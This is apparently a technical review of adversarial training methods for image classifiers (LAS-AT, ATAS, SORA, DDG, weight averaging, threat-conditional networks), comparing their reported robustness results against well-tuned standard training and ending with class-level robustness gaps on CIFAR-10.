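Stopping PGD early gives each image its own number of attack steps, but researchers still have to write the stopping rule by hand. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, instead trained a second network to choose the attack for each image, which makes training take more computation. Other researchers reduce computation by taking a single attack step, and the size of that step can determine whether the network becomes robust at all.

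### A second network that chooses the attack

LAS-AT (adversarial training with a learnable attack strategy) trains an image classifier, called the target network, together with a strategy network. The strategy network takes an image and assigns probabilities to possible values of the maximum perturbation size ε, the step size and the number of steps. Training samples one combination from these probabilities and uses it to run PGD against the target network. Because the strategy network's only input is the image, it can adapt to the target network's progress only through changes in its own weights.

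The target network trains on the attacked images as usual. The strategy network trains to raise the score

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p(a \mid x)}\big[L_1 + \alpha L_2 + \beta L_3\big]$$

where a is a combination of settings. L₁ is the target network's loss on the attacked image. For the other two terms, the algorithm makes one trial update of the target network on the attacked images. L₂ is minus the updated network's loss under a reference attack, such as ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255, and L₃ is minus its loss on the clean image. With invented losses and α = β = 1, three choices of ε might score as follows:

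| | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the attacked image | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Loss after the update, reference attack | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Loss after the update, clean image | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Score | −1.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

With L₁ alone, 16/255 would be the best choice, because a larger ε allows a stronger attack. Adding the other two terms makes 8/255 the best. In practice one update barely changes a network, so the losses after it would differ much less than in the table, and α and β would have to be large to offset L₁. Jia and colleagues expect a mix of weak and strong attacks early in training, when both succeed, and stronger attacks later. But L₁ rewards a higher loss even when a weaker attack already succeeds, so any preference for weak attacks must come from L₂ and L₃.

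The number of steps is a whole number, so gradients cannot pass through it to the strategy network. LAS-AT therefore uses REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that needs only the score of each sampled combination:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(L_1 + \alpha L_2 + \beta L_3)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(a \mid x; \theta)\big]$$

On average, this shifts probability towards combinations with higher scores. Computing a score requires the chosen attack, a trial update, a second attack of ten steps and a pass on the clean image, so each update of the strategy network roughly doubles the attack computation of standard adversarial training.

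*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* gives AutoAttack results for LAS-AWP, which combines the paper's method with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). On ResNet-18, LAS-AWP reached 49.46% on CIFAR-10, 27.23% on CIFAR-100 and 18.21% on Tiny ImageNet, the highest in each comparison. None of the comparisons includes standard adversarial training or AWP alone. The CIFAR-10 result is only one point above that of a ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues trained with standard adversarial training, and clean accuracy is similar. Weight perturbation alone added 1.8 points in Li and Spratling's ablation on a wide network, so it could explain the whole difference.

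### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Ten-step PGD needs ten gradient computations before the network can learn anything from a batch. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one. It moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Training on such images can fail abruptly. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The network adapts to one type of attack and becomes vulnerable to PGD even on the training images, whereas robust overfitting affects only test images.

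Results in *SORA* for PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, show what has gone wrong. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at different test ε, after training at 8/255:

| | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with FGSM, FGSM attack | 38.17 | 91.33 | 58.07 | 49.33 |
| Trained with FGSM, PGD attack | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Trained with PGD-10, FGSM attack | 70.87 | 64.14 | 50.86 | 40.66 |
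| Trained with PGD-10, PGD attack | 70.50 | 63.10 | 45.94 | 30.32 |

The network trained with FGSM is much more accurate at a perturbation size of 5/255 than at 3/255, even though a larger perturbation should do more damage, as it does to the network trained with PGD. Training with FGSM has lowered the loss around the points where the single step lands but left it high between those points and the original example. PGD finds these high-loss points because it takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

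A larger step makes the attack stronger, which makes the network more robust as long as training stays stable, but it also makes collapse more likely. A common remedy is to start from random noise. FGSM-RS starts at a random point within the ε-ball, usually takes a step of 10/255 and projects the result back into the ball. N-FGSM adds noise of up to 2ε, takes a step of ε and skips the projection, so a pixel value can change by as much as 24/255 when ε is 8/255. Both methods use the same step size for every image.

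### A step size from the length of the gradient

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), Huang, Fan and colleagues tested whether some images are more likely than others to cause the collapse. They trained ResNet-18 with FGSM-RS for 30 epochs at a step size that did not cause collapse, and recorded the average length of the loss gradient at each image. They then trained new networks on only the 20, 30 or 40 per cent of images with the shortest gradients, or on similar shares with the longest, for the same number of updates. At a step size of 10/255, every network stayed stable. As the step size increased, the networks trained on images with long gradients collapsed first.

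A long gradient means that the loss changes quickly with the input. FGSM ignores the gradient's length, but Huang and colleagues' method, ATAS (adversarial training with adaptive step size), uses it to give such images smaller steps. For image i in epoch j,

$$v_i^j = \beta\, v_i^{j-1} + (1-\beta)\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha_i^j = \frac{\gamma}{c + \sqrt{v_i^j}}$$

where v is a running average of the squared gradient length. With the settings recommended for CIFAR-10 (c = 0.01 and γ = 2cε), an image whose average gradient length is 0.01 gets a step of 8/255, one at 0.03 gets 4/255, and no image gets more than 16/255.

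A small step from a random start cannot reach every part of the ball, so ATAS starts each attack from the image's perturbation in the previous epoch. Setting the step sizes adds almost no running time because the attack already computes the gradient. Storing the perturbations takes memory, however, and *SORA* reports that ATAS did not fit on the graphics card used for Tiny ImageNet.

In an earlier version with random starts, the adaptive steps averaged 10.8/255 and a wide network did not collapse. Huang and colleagues point out that this average is larger than the fixed 8/255 step of their FGSM-RS baseline, so smaller steps overall do not explain the gain in stability. They also prove that ATAS converges faster than the same method with a fixed step, but the proof assumes a loss that is convex in the weights and concave in the input, which does not hold for deep networks.

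### A step size from curvature

*SORA* proposes a method of the same name, short for second-order adaptive, which estimates how far a step can go before the loss starts to fall. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, p its sign and H the matrix of second derivatives. Along the direction p, the loss is approximately

$$L(x + \alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\,\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\, p^\top H p$$

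Computing H would be far too slow, but comparing the slope at the two ends of a step gives the curvature. If g′ is the gradient after a step of size α, the peak of the approximation lies at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p^\top g' / \|g\|_1}$$

If the slope halves over a step of 8/255, it should reach zero at 16/255. Training already computes g for the attack and can obtain g′ during the weight update, so the estimate adds almost no computation.

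In practice, SORA replaces the formula's numerator with a constant of 0.02 (5.1/255), averages the slope ratio over recent batches and caps α\* at 2ε. The resulting rule shortens the step when the slope falls quickly, but it no longer estimates the peak. With ε = 8/255, α\* is 10.2/255 when the slope halves and reaches the cap of 16/255 when the slope keeps more than about 68% of its initial value. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and α\*.

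Unlike ATAS, SORA uses one α\* for the whole batch, computed from earlier batches. The researchers' reason is that the collapse affects all images at once. The method therefore adapts to the state of the network but not to individual examples.

On CIFAR-10, SORA hardly adapts at all, because α\* stays at its cap after a few early batches. What the results test there is mainly the random variation in step size. The table shows averages over three runs on PreActResNet-18. The PGD-10 attack appears to use the same ε as the training:

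| | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM, clean | 87.40 | 79.05 | 69.36 | 61.20 |
| ATAS, clean | 90.63 | 87.25 | 86.89 | 83.89 |
| SORA, clean | 87.85 | 79.90 | 72.18 | 67.66 |
| N-FGSM, PGD-10 | 66.44 | 48.73 | 37.54 | 29.23 |
| ATAS, PGD-10 | 61.53 | 41.91 | 12.08 | 8.86 |
| SORA, PGD-10 | 66.86 | 48.64 | 37.32 | 27.12 |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, SORA and the fixed rule N-FGSM are about equally robust (48.64% and 48.73%), and SORA's clean accuracy is 0.85 points higher. At 16/255, SORA's clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher than N-FGSM's, but its accuracy under PGD is 2.1 points lower.

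ATAS has the highest clean accuracy at every ε, but its accuracy under PGD falls to 12.08% at 12/255, with a standard deviation of almost ten points across runs. This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' claim that ATAS consistently mitigates catastrophic overfitting at various ε. The figures come from a competing group that used recommended settings and did not search for better ones at 12/255. ATAS can therefore fail at that ε, but other settings might have kept it stable.

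At 8/255, ATAS looks better when compared with a weaker fixed attack. N-FGSM with half its usual step reached 86.57% accuracy on clean images and 39.84% under PGD-10, and ATAS beats it by 0.7 and 2.1 points. The difference may come from the individual step sizes, but it could also come from the stored perturbations.

### Stability on other data, and the price of a second step

SORA's step size does change during training on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. The table compares methods on PreActResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. A pass here is one forward and one backward computation through the network for a batch:

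| | Passes | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 2 | 79.05 | 43.95 | 74.86 | 1.90 |
| ATAS | 2 | 87.25 | 37.25 | 62.50 | 0.94 |
| SORA | 2 | 79.90 | 43.83 | 84.88 | 35.54 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 83.78 | 42.30 | 83.49 | 40.84 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 79.37 | 46.15 | 77.62 | 50.70 |

N-FGSM and ATAS collapse on PathMNIST, while SORA stays robust. In an ablation, this robustness depended on the adaptive step. Removing it lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, whereas removing the random variation made almost no difference.

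The comparison favours SORA in one respect, because its researchers chose two of its three settings on PathMNIST. They emphasise that they use the same settings for every dataset, but CIFAR-10 was too easy to distinguish between the options. Raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 would have reduced PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST to 19.90%. N-FGSM also improved on PathMNIST when its usual step size was halved, reaching 37.08% under PGD-10, though it lost nine points on CIFAR-10 with the same setting. On TissueMNIST, a set of kidney cell images for which the researchers tuned nothing, N-FGSM was stable and slightly more robust than SORA under AutoAttack, at 48.15% against 47.06%. SORA did better on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 18.56% against 15.52%, but in only a single run.

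A plain two-step attack, PGD-2, is another alternative to adaptive step sizes. It needs 50% more passes than SORA, but with fixed steps it remained stable on both datasets in the table. On PathMNIST, its accuracy under AutoAttack was five points higher than SORA's. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 points lower, but accuracy on clean images was almost four points higher. SORA's main advantage is that it avoids most collapses without the extra pass or a separate search for a step size on each dataset. Adapting the step size has added little robustness where a fixed single step is already stable.

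### Setting ε and the label by confidence

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* also examines which images cause the collapse. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a single-step attack and divided each batch of 128 images into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class. They raised ε to 16/255 for one group and kept it at 8/255 for the others. Training stayed stable when the larger ε was used on the most confident group, but the network was much more likely to collapse when it was used on the least confident group, which consisted mostly of misclassified images.

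This agrees with Huang and colleagues' experiment, since the cross-entropy gradient tends to be larger when the correct class has a low probability. It also fits the view in *SORA* that the collapse is global. A minority of images can trigger it, but the whole network then loses its robustness.

A finer experiment split each batch into 32 groups of four. Lowering ε to 4/255 for the least confident group alone raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, PGD accuracy by 0.47 and C&W accuracy by 0.41. This is consistent with the experiment behind MART, in which leaving misclassified images unperturbed hurt robustness, but using a weak attack on them worked almost as well as PGD.

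The researchers then varied the labels across eight groups of images, divided by confidence. Lowering the target for the strongest wrong class by 0.1 in the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.18 points and PGD accuracy by 1.40 points, but didn't clearly change accuracy under C&W. The same change in the middle groups made training unstable, perhaps because images move in and out of those groups quickly.

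Their method, distribution-aware dynamic guidance (DDG), sets ε by an image's confidence rank r within the batch:

$$\varepsilon_i = \tfrac{8}{255} + \tfrac{2}{255}\big[\tanh(r_i - 8) - \tanh(120 - r_i)\big]$$

The paper ranks images from most to least confident, but the formula would then give the most confident image the smallest ε, the opposite of what the researchers intend. The ranks must run from least to most confident. In a batch of 128, about eight of the least confident images then get an ε near 4/255, about eight of the most confident get one near 12/255, and the rest keep 8/255, so DDG changes ε for only about an eighth of the images.

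DDG first softens the labels in the same way for every image. If the attack fools the network, DDG raises the target for the correct class, by more when accuracy on the batch is low, and lowers the target for the strongest wrong class by 1/L, where L is the number of classes. Suppose there are ten classes, the softened label is 0.82 for the correct class and 0.02 for each other class, and half the batch resists the attack. The targets for a fooled image then become 1.22 for the correct class and −0.08 for the strongest wrong one. Its targets now add up to 1.3 instead of 1, so fooled images also get more weight in the loss. DDG also penalizes changes in the output during the attack step, more strongly for fooled images and for those with a small ε.

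On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the best checkpoints gave:

| | Attack steps in training | Clean | PGD-10 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1 | 80.35 | 49.83 | 47.37 | 44.54 |
| FGSM-PGK | 1 | 81.52 | 56.14 | 50.90 | 48.94 |
| TDAT | 1 | 82.46 | 56.36 | 49.99 | 48.06 |
| DDG | 1 | 82.67 | 60.44 | 49.86 | 48.08 |
| LAS-AWP | 10 | 82.92 | 56.37 | 51.53 | 49.46 |

The experiments build on TDAT, a single-step method with softened labels. FGSM-PGK reuses perturbations from earlier in training. DDG beats TDAT by four points under PGD-10 and by 0.02 points under AutoAttack. FGSM-PGK is almost a point more robust than either. On CIFAR-100, DDG again beats TDAT under PGD-10, but the two are nearly level under AutoAttack, at 26.54% for DDG and 26.61% for TDAT.

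The change in labels probably explains much of the misleading PGD gain. As the researchers increased the reduction for the strongest wrong class from zero to 1.2 times its normal size, PGD-10 accuracy rose from 58.77% to 60.72% while C&W accuracy fell from 51.02% to 49.89%. They suggest that sharper class boundaries make it harder to push an image towards wrong classes in general but easier to push it towards one particular class. MART's boosted cross-entropy also penalises the strongest wrong class, and its advantage under PGD disappeared under AutoAttack.

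The individual ε values look more useful. Removing them lowered clean accuracy by 0.97 points, PGD-10 accuracy by 0.90 and C&W accuracy by 0.28, so they improved clean accuracy without an obvious loss of robustness. But the ablation has no AutoAttack results, and the 0.28-point gain under C&W could be chance.

DDG is also slightly more stable than TDAT late in training. Its AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.02 points between the best and last checkpoints, while TDAT's fell by 0.80. The researchers estimate that DDG needs about a tenth of the computation of MART and LAS-AWP. The reduction is smaller when measured in passes against standard ten-step training, from eleven to about two, and every single-step method in the table achieves it, including those with a fixed ε.

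## How the gains compare with well-tuned standard training

Three research groups trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training at ε = 8/255 and measured AutoAttack accuracies of 44.37%, 47.95% and 48.57%. The four-point difference between the lowest and highest is larger than most gains that adaptive methods show over their own baselines. A method can therefore appear to beat standard training just because its baseline was weak.

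### What a fair comparison needs

The new method and the baseline should use the same architecture and training set, and both should be evaluated with AutoAttack. GAIRAT and MAIL-AT improved accuracy by more than five points under PGD but reduced it under AutoAttack.

Researchers have to choose both models' checkpoints by the same rule, because robust overfitting would otherwise lower the robust accuracy of whichever model they tested later in training. Weight averaging raises robust accuracy in standard training too, so the baseline should use it whenever the new method does.

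Finally, the comparison needs a baseline trained at several perturbation sizes, as in Balaji and colleagues' test of IAAT. Plotting these standard models' robust accuracy against their clean accuracy gives a curve. A method improves on standard training only if its result lies above that curve, because standard training can match any point on the curve with a different perturbation size.

### Ordinary settings can outweigh a new method

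Rice and colleagues matched the robust accuracy of TRADES against ℓ∞ attacks just by stopping standard training early. Early stopping also helped against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 128/255, where it cut the robust error on CIFAR-10 from 31.1% to 28.4%.

Pang and colleagues listed the training settings of 21 papers and found little agreement. Customized adversarial training used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, MMA training and friendly adversarial training used 2 × 10⁻⁴, and dynamic adversarial training used 1 × 10⁻⁴. Their initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3.

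To measure what such differences do, Pang and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-18 for 110 epochs with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 128, then changed one setting at a time:

| Change | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Softened labels (smoothing of 0.3) | 82.51 | 54.34 | 49.24 |
| Stored batch-normalization statistics during the attack | 83.48 | 53.64 | 48.75 |
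| Adam optimizer | 83.20 | 48.87 | 44.04 |
| AdamW optimizer | 81.68 | 46.58 | 42.39 |

Softening every label by the same amount raises AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 points, more than twice what the individual weights added in ISEAT or VIR-AT. The change to batch normalization, a step that rescales the network's internal values, raises clean accuracy by almost a point without reducing robustness. Increasing the batch size to 512 lowered PGD-10 accuracy to 50.69%, but raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of the drop.

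Weight decay had a larger effect, and a slightly different value lowered robust accuracy by more than seven points. On a wide network, a smaller weight decay made training faster but robust overfitting worse. Early stopping did not fully solve this, because a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ still gave the best robustness when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting began. The original TRADES code and the code of Rice and colleagues differ in weight decay, the random start of the attack and batch normalization, which together can shift robust accuracy by about five points.

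Poor settings can also hide a real improvement. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with settings tuned for standard training, it reached the highest AutoAttack score then published. The comparison in *Generalist++* may have a similar problem. Wang, Mo and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 models, including the standard model that scored 44.37%, with a weight decay of 3.5 × 10⁻³, seven times the value that Pang and colleagues recommend.

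### Three losses under one protocol

Gowal and colleagues, in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, compared standard training, TRADES and MART with most of these settings held constant. They trained a wide network with 36 million parameters (WideResNet-28-10) twice for each setting and chose both the checkpoint and the better of the two models by accuracy under PGD-40 on 1,024 held-out images. For the final test they combined the two PGD versions in AutoAttack with a further strong attack, MultiTargeted. On two published models, the result was within 0.1 points of the full AutoAttack score. They trained the standard baseline ten times and report a spread of about a quarter of a point in its robust accuracy:

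| | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| MART | 80.51 | 51.93 | 90.45 | 58.25 |

The extra data are 500,000 unlabelled images, to which a separate classifier assigned labels. Adding them to standard training raises robust accuracy by 7.6 points, while neither change to the loss raises it by more than 1.2.

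TRADES keeps a lead of about one point in both settings, whereas Rice and colleagues found that early stopping removed its advantage. Without the extra data, MART matches TRADES but has 2.2 points less clean accuracy, and with the extra data it is no better than standard training. Gowal and colleagues also found that MART tends to mask gradients against weak attacks. In an extreme case, a much larger MART network had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

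A larger training ε explains much of the remaining gain. Standard training at ε = 8.8/255 performed about as well as TRADES. Compared with MART, it was 1.6 points more accurate on clean images and only 0.3 points less robust. MART's per-example weighting therefore seems to give a slightly worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than standard training can reach by changing ε.

### Weight averaging compared with adaptivity

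The same study found that weight averaging, without extra data, improved standard training by as much as TRADES did. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, provide a more direct comparison with an adaptive method. They trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each method, with and without averaging, and tested the best checkpoints with AutoAttack:

| | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
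| Standard | 82.3 | 46.7 |
| Standard, weight averaging | 81.9 | 49.6 |
| TRADES | 82.3 | 48.3 |
| TRADES, weight averaging | 81.2 | 49.7 |
| Friendly | 84.6 | 45.7 |
| Friendly, weight averaging | 85.2 | 48.6 |

Averaging adds 2.9 points of robust accuracy to both standard training and friendly adversarial training. Stopping the attack early lowers robust accuracy by one point in both cases. Averaging also shrinks the advantage of TRADES over standard training from 1.6 points to 0.1.

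In the table, when both methods use averaging, friendly adversarial training scores 3.3 points higher than standard training on clean images but one point lower under AutoAttack. Comparing it with standard training without averaging can mislead, because friendly adversarial training with averaging then scores higher on both, by 2.9 points on clean images and 1.9 under AutoAttack.

Wei and colleagues chose each checkpoint by the sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy, because they also wanted to protect the weakest classes. This rule may give slightly lower average scores than the usual one, but they used it for every method in the table. At the last checkpoint, averaging adds only 1.3 points to standard training and 1.1 to friendly adversarial training, so its benefit also depends on the checkpoint.

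Few adaptive methods gain as much as weight averaging, which needs no information about individual images and no additional attacks. The ε rules of Fakorede, Atsague and Tian added about two points under AutoAttack, and DyART added 1.5 when both it and the baseline used averaging. But Yang, Kong and Kim found that averaging lowered MART's robust accuracy at the usual weight decay, so a fair test of a new loss should include results with and without averaging.

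### Recent results on the same small network

The strongest recent results on PreActResNet-18 come from methods that treat every image alike. ReBAT (2023) is based on viewing adversarial training as a game between the network and the attacker, and is designed to keep either from becoming too strong. It uses weight averaging and halves the learning rate at each scheduled drop, whereas standard training usually cuts it to a tenth.

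RPAT (robust perception adversarial training) adds a new penalty, motivated by a finding in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025). In a network trained by the standard method, successful attacks change the output scores less than failed ones do. Wang and Liu conclude that the network already keeps its scores stable on hard examples, but that the decision boundary is too close to them. If so, pushing the scores to change even less, as many adaptive methods do, is the wrong remedy.

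Their penalty instead encourages the scores to change at a steady rate between the clean image x and the attacked image x′. With x̃ as the point a fraction α of the way along, and z as the scores, the penalty is the mean squared difference between

$$\frac{z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)}{\alpha} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{z(x') - z(\tilde{x})}{1-\alpha}$$

Wang and Liu use α = 0.5. If an attack lowers the correct class's score from 4 to 1, the penalty for that score is zero when the score at the midpoint is 2.5. If the midpoint score is 3.5, the score changes at a rate of −1 in the first half and −5 in the second, and the squared difference is 16. The formula and its weight are the same for hard and easy images.

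RPAT combined with ReBAT gave the best AutoAttack accuracy in the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison. The five methods in the lower rows set the loss or ε for individual examples. EWAT weights each image by how uncertain the prediction is, and SOVR changes the form of the loss for selected hard images.

| PreActResNet-18 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, weight averaging | 83.50 | 49.89 |
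| ReBAT | 82.09 | 50.72 |
| ReBAT with RPAT | 82.63 | 51.00 |
| SOVR | 81.90 | 49.40 |
| EWAT | 82.80 | 48.20 |
| MAIL | 79.50 | 39.60 |
| GAIRAT | 78.70 | 37.70 |
| MMA | 85.50 | 37.20 |

All five per-example methods are less robust than standard training with weight averaging, but the comparison isn't controlled because Wang and Liu took many scores from earlier papers with different settings. On a wider network, SOVR is slightly more robust than standard training with weight averaging (53.10% against 52.65%) but 2.7 points less accurate on clean images.

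RPAT's gain depends on the baseline. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with standard training and no weight averaging by 1.26 points, from 46.74% to 48.00%, and slightly raised clean accuracy. It gained 0.28 points when added to ReBAT, and it slightly lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES. Much of its gain on a weak baseline seems to overlap with the gains from weight averaging and a better learning-rate schedule.

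Wang and Liu also tried raising the training ε from 8/255 to 10/255 after the first cut in the learning rate. This increased ReBAT's AutoAttack accuracy slightly, from 50.72% to 50.91%, but reduced its clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%. Someone comparing only robust accuracy would miss the loss on clean images.

### The top of the leaderboard

Scores on the public leaderboard are much higher than any of these. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists three models for the CIFAR-10 ranking of RobustBench at ε = 8/255:

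| Entry | Architecture | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.1 |

The page shows only three results, so newer models may rank higher on the leaderboard itself. RobustBench standardizes the attack, and its maintainers offer to add stronger or adaptive attacks. But the ranked models differ in size and training data, so a high rank does not by itself show that the training method is better.

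WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters, about 24 times as many as ResNet-18. In the 2020 experiments of Gowal and colleagues, moving from 36 million to 186 million parameters raised the robust accuracy of standard training from 50.80% to 52.91%. Larger models, a different activation function and weight averaging together brought the best result without extra data to 57.20%. With the extra 500,000 images, the best result was 65.88%, 8.7 points higher. On the same 32 processor cores, WideResNet-70-16 took four hours of training to reach its peak accuracy, and the 36-million-parameter network took an hour and a quarter.

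CodeSOTA lists only an architecture and a score for each model, so its figures don't show how much of the remaining five-point gap between 65.88% and the top entry comes from generated training images and how much from computation. They also don't show whether any of the three models used per-example settings. The 2020 experiments do show that data and scale can add far more robust accuracy than adaptive methods have added on a fixed network.

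### One model tested at several perturbation sizes

All of these rankings use attacks at 8/255. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a standard ResNet-18 at each of five perturbation sizes and tested every model at all five. They also trained a single network, TCN (threat conditional network), that takes ε as an additional input. A small module converts ε into a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's internal features h:

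$$h \;\longmapsto\; \big(1 + \Gamma(\epsilon)\big) \odot h + B(\epsilon)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The modules add 4.6% to the number of parameters. During training, ε varies at random among the five sizes, with extra weight on zero. In the main test, TCN receives the actual ε of the attack. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training ε | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
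|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 27.78 | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 83.65 | 71.31 | 41.12 | 7.12 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 82.85 | 75.03 | 51.65 | 17.95 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 80.64 | 74.22 | 56.07 | 26.78 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 74.32 | 68.10 | 56.97 | 31.29 |
| TCN | 93.85 | 84.25 | 73.92 | 54.66 | 25.28 |

Which standard model is best depends on the perturbation size used in the test. Training at 4/255 gives about six points higher accuracy than training at 8/255 when the attack uses 1/255 or 2/255, but 4.5 points lower when it uses 8/255. If the models were compared only at 8/255, the one trained at 4/255 would simply look worse. An adaptive method that uses smaller perturbations for many images may likewise do better against weak attacks than its published score suggests.

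The table lists each perturbation size separately because an average would depend on which sizes it included. Three of the five sizes here are 2/255 or less, and averaging all five would put training at 4/255 first among the standard models, with 65.2%, compared with 63.0% for training at 8/255.

Hou and Liu's AutoAttack results contradict their claim that TCN matches or beats the best standard model at every test size and under every attack. At 8/255, TCN leads the matching standard model by two points under PGD (45.16% against 43.10%) but trails it by six under AutoAttack. On a wide network, it leads by 1.5 points under PGD but trails by 13 under AutoAttack.

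Giving TCN the attack's ε also makes its row in the table look better than a real defence could be, because a defender rarely knows how strongly an attacker has altered an image. No single setting of ε gives both the best clean accuracy and the best accuracy under attack. With ε fixed at 0, TCN keeps its 93.85% clean accuracy but has only 11.68% under PGD at 8/255. With ε fixed at 8/255, it has 45.16% under that attack and 87.44% on clean images.

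The standard baseline is also weak. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 31.29%, 17 points below what Pang and colleagues measured for ResNet-18. Robust overfitting is a likely cause, because Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 1/25 of the value in Pang and colleagues' baseline.

As another control, they trained a standard network with ε drawn at random rather than matched to the image. It had 87.59% clean accuracy and 39.21% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Linear interpolation between the models trained at 4/255 and 8/255 gives about 37.9% PGD accuracy at the same clean accuracy. The true curve may bend above that line, and the test did not use AutoAttack, but the result raises the possibility that varying ε helps even when its values are assigned to images arbitrarily. Methods such as IAAT should therefore also be compared with a control that assigns the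 same set of perturbation sizes to images at random.

### Does friendly adversarial training beat a smaller ε?

Results at different training sizes also give a rough price for clean accuracy, against which to judge friendly adversarial training. The table shows how many points of clean accuracy each change gained and how many points of robust accuracy it lost at 8/255:

| Change | Clean gained | Robust lost | Gained per point lost |
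|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, with weight averaging (Wei and colleagues) | 3.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Friendly, most robust schedule (Pang and colleagues) | 4.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Uniform ε from 8.8/255 to 8/255 (Gowal and colleagues) | 2.7 | 0.85 | 3.2 |
| Uniform ε from 8/255 to 4/255 (Hou and Liu) | 4.4 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

Friendly adversarial training looks about as good as lowering ε slightly near 8/255, and clearly better than halving it. As ε falls, each point of clean accuracy gained probably loses more robustness, because the first reductions remove perturbations that added little robustness. ReBAT fits this pattern, since lowering ε from 10/255 to 8/255 raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and reduced robustness by only 0.2 points.

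The rows come from different networks, and the last one uses a badly overfitted baseline, so standard training just below 8/255 could offer a better or worse trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than friendly adversarial training. The choice of checkpoint can also change the trade-off. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, training above 8/255 raised robust accuracy at the end of training but hardly raised its peak. Settling the question would require training standard ResNet-18 models at 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255 with weight averaging and evaluating them with AutoAttack.

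## What instance-level methods do to the weakest classes

The accuracies so far are averages over all test images, so they don't show how much robustness differs between classes. In adversarially trained networks, the differences are large. A network with 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 might resist attacks on 70% of the automobile images but only 20% of the cat images. Because some classes contain more hard images than others, a method that sets ε, the loss or the attack length for each image can widen or narrow this gap while barely changing the average.

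### Unequal robustness on balanced data

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, trained a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of training images in every class. After ordinary training, clean accuracy on cats, the weakest class, was about 9 points below the 92.9% average. After adversarial training, it was about 30 points below the 78.9% average, and robust accuracy on cats was more than 30 points below the 48.8% average.

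Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, give figures for the two hardest and two easiest classes. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who proposed DyART.) They used PreActResNet-18 and tested with PGD at 8/255. Converted from errors to accuracies, their results are:

| | Cat | Dog | Automobile | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ordinary training | 88.7 | 90.0 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
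| Clean, adversarial training | 65.2 | 73.1 | 93.9 | 93.6 |
| PGD, ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, adversarial training | 17.3 | 33.6 | 65.7 | 59.2 |

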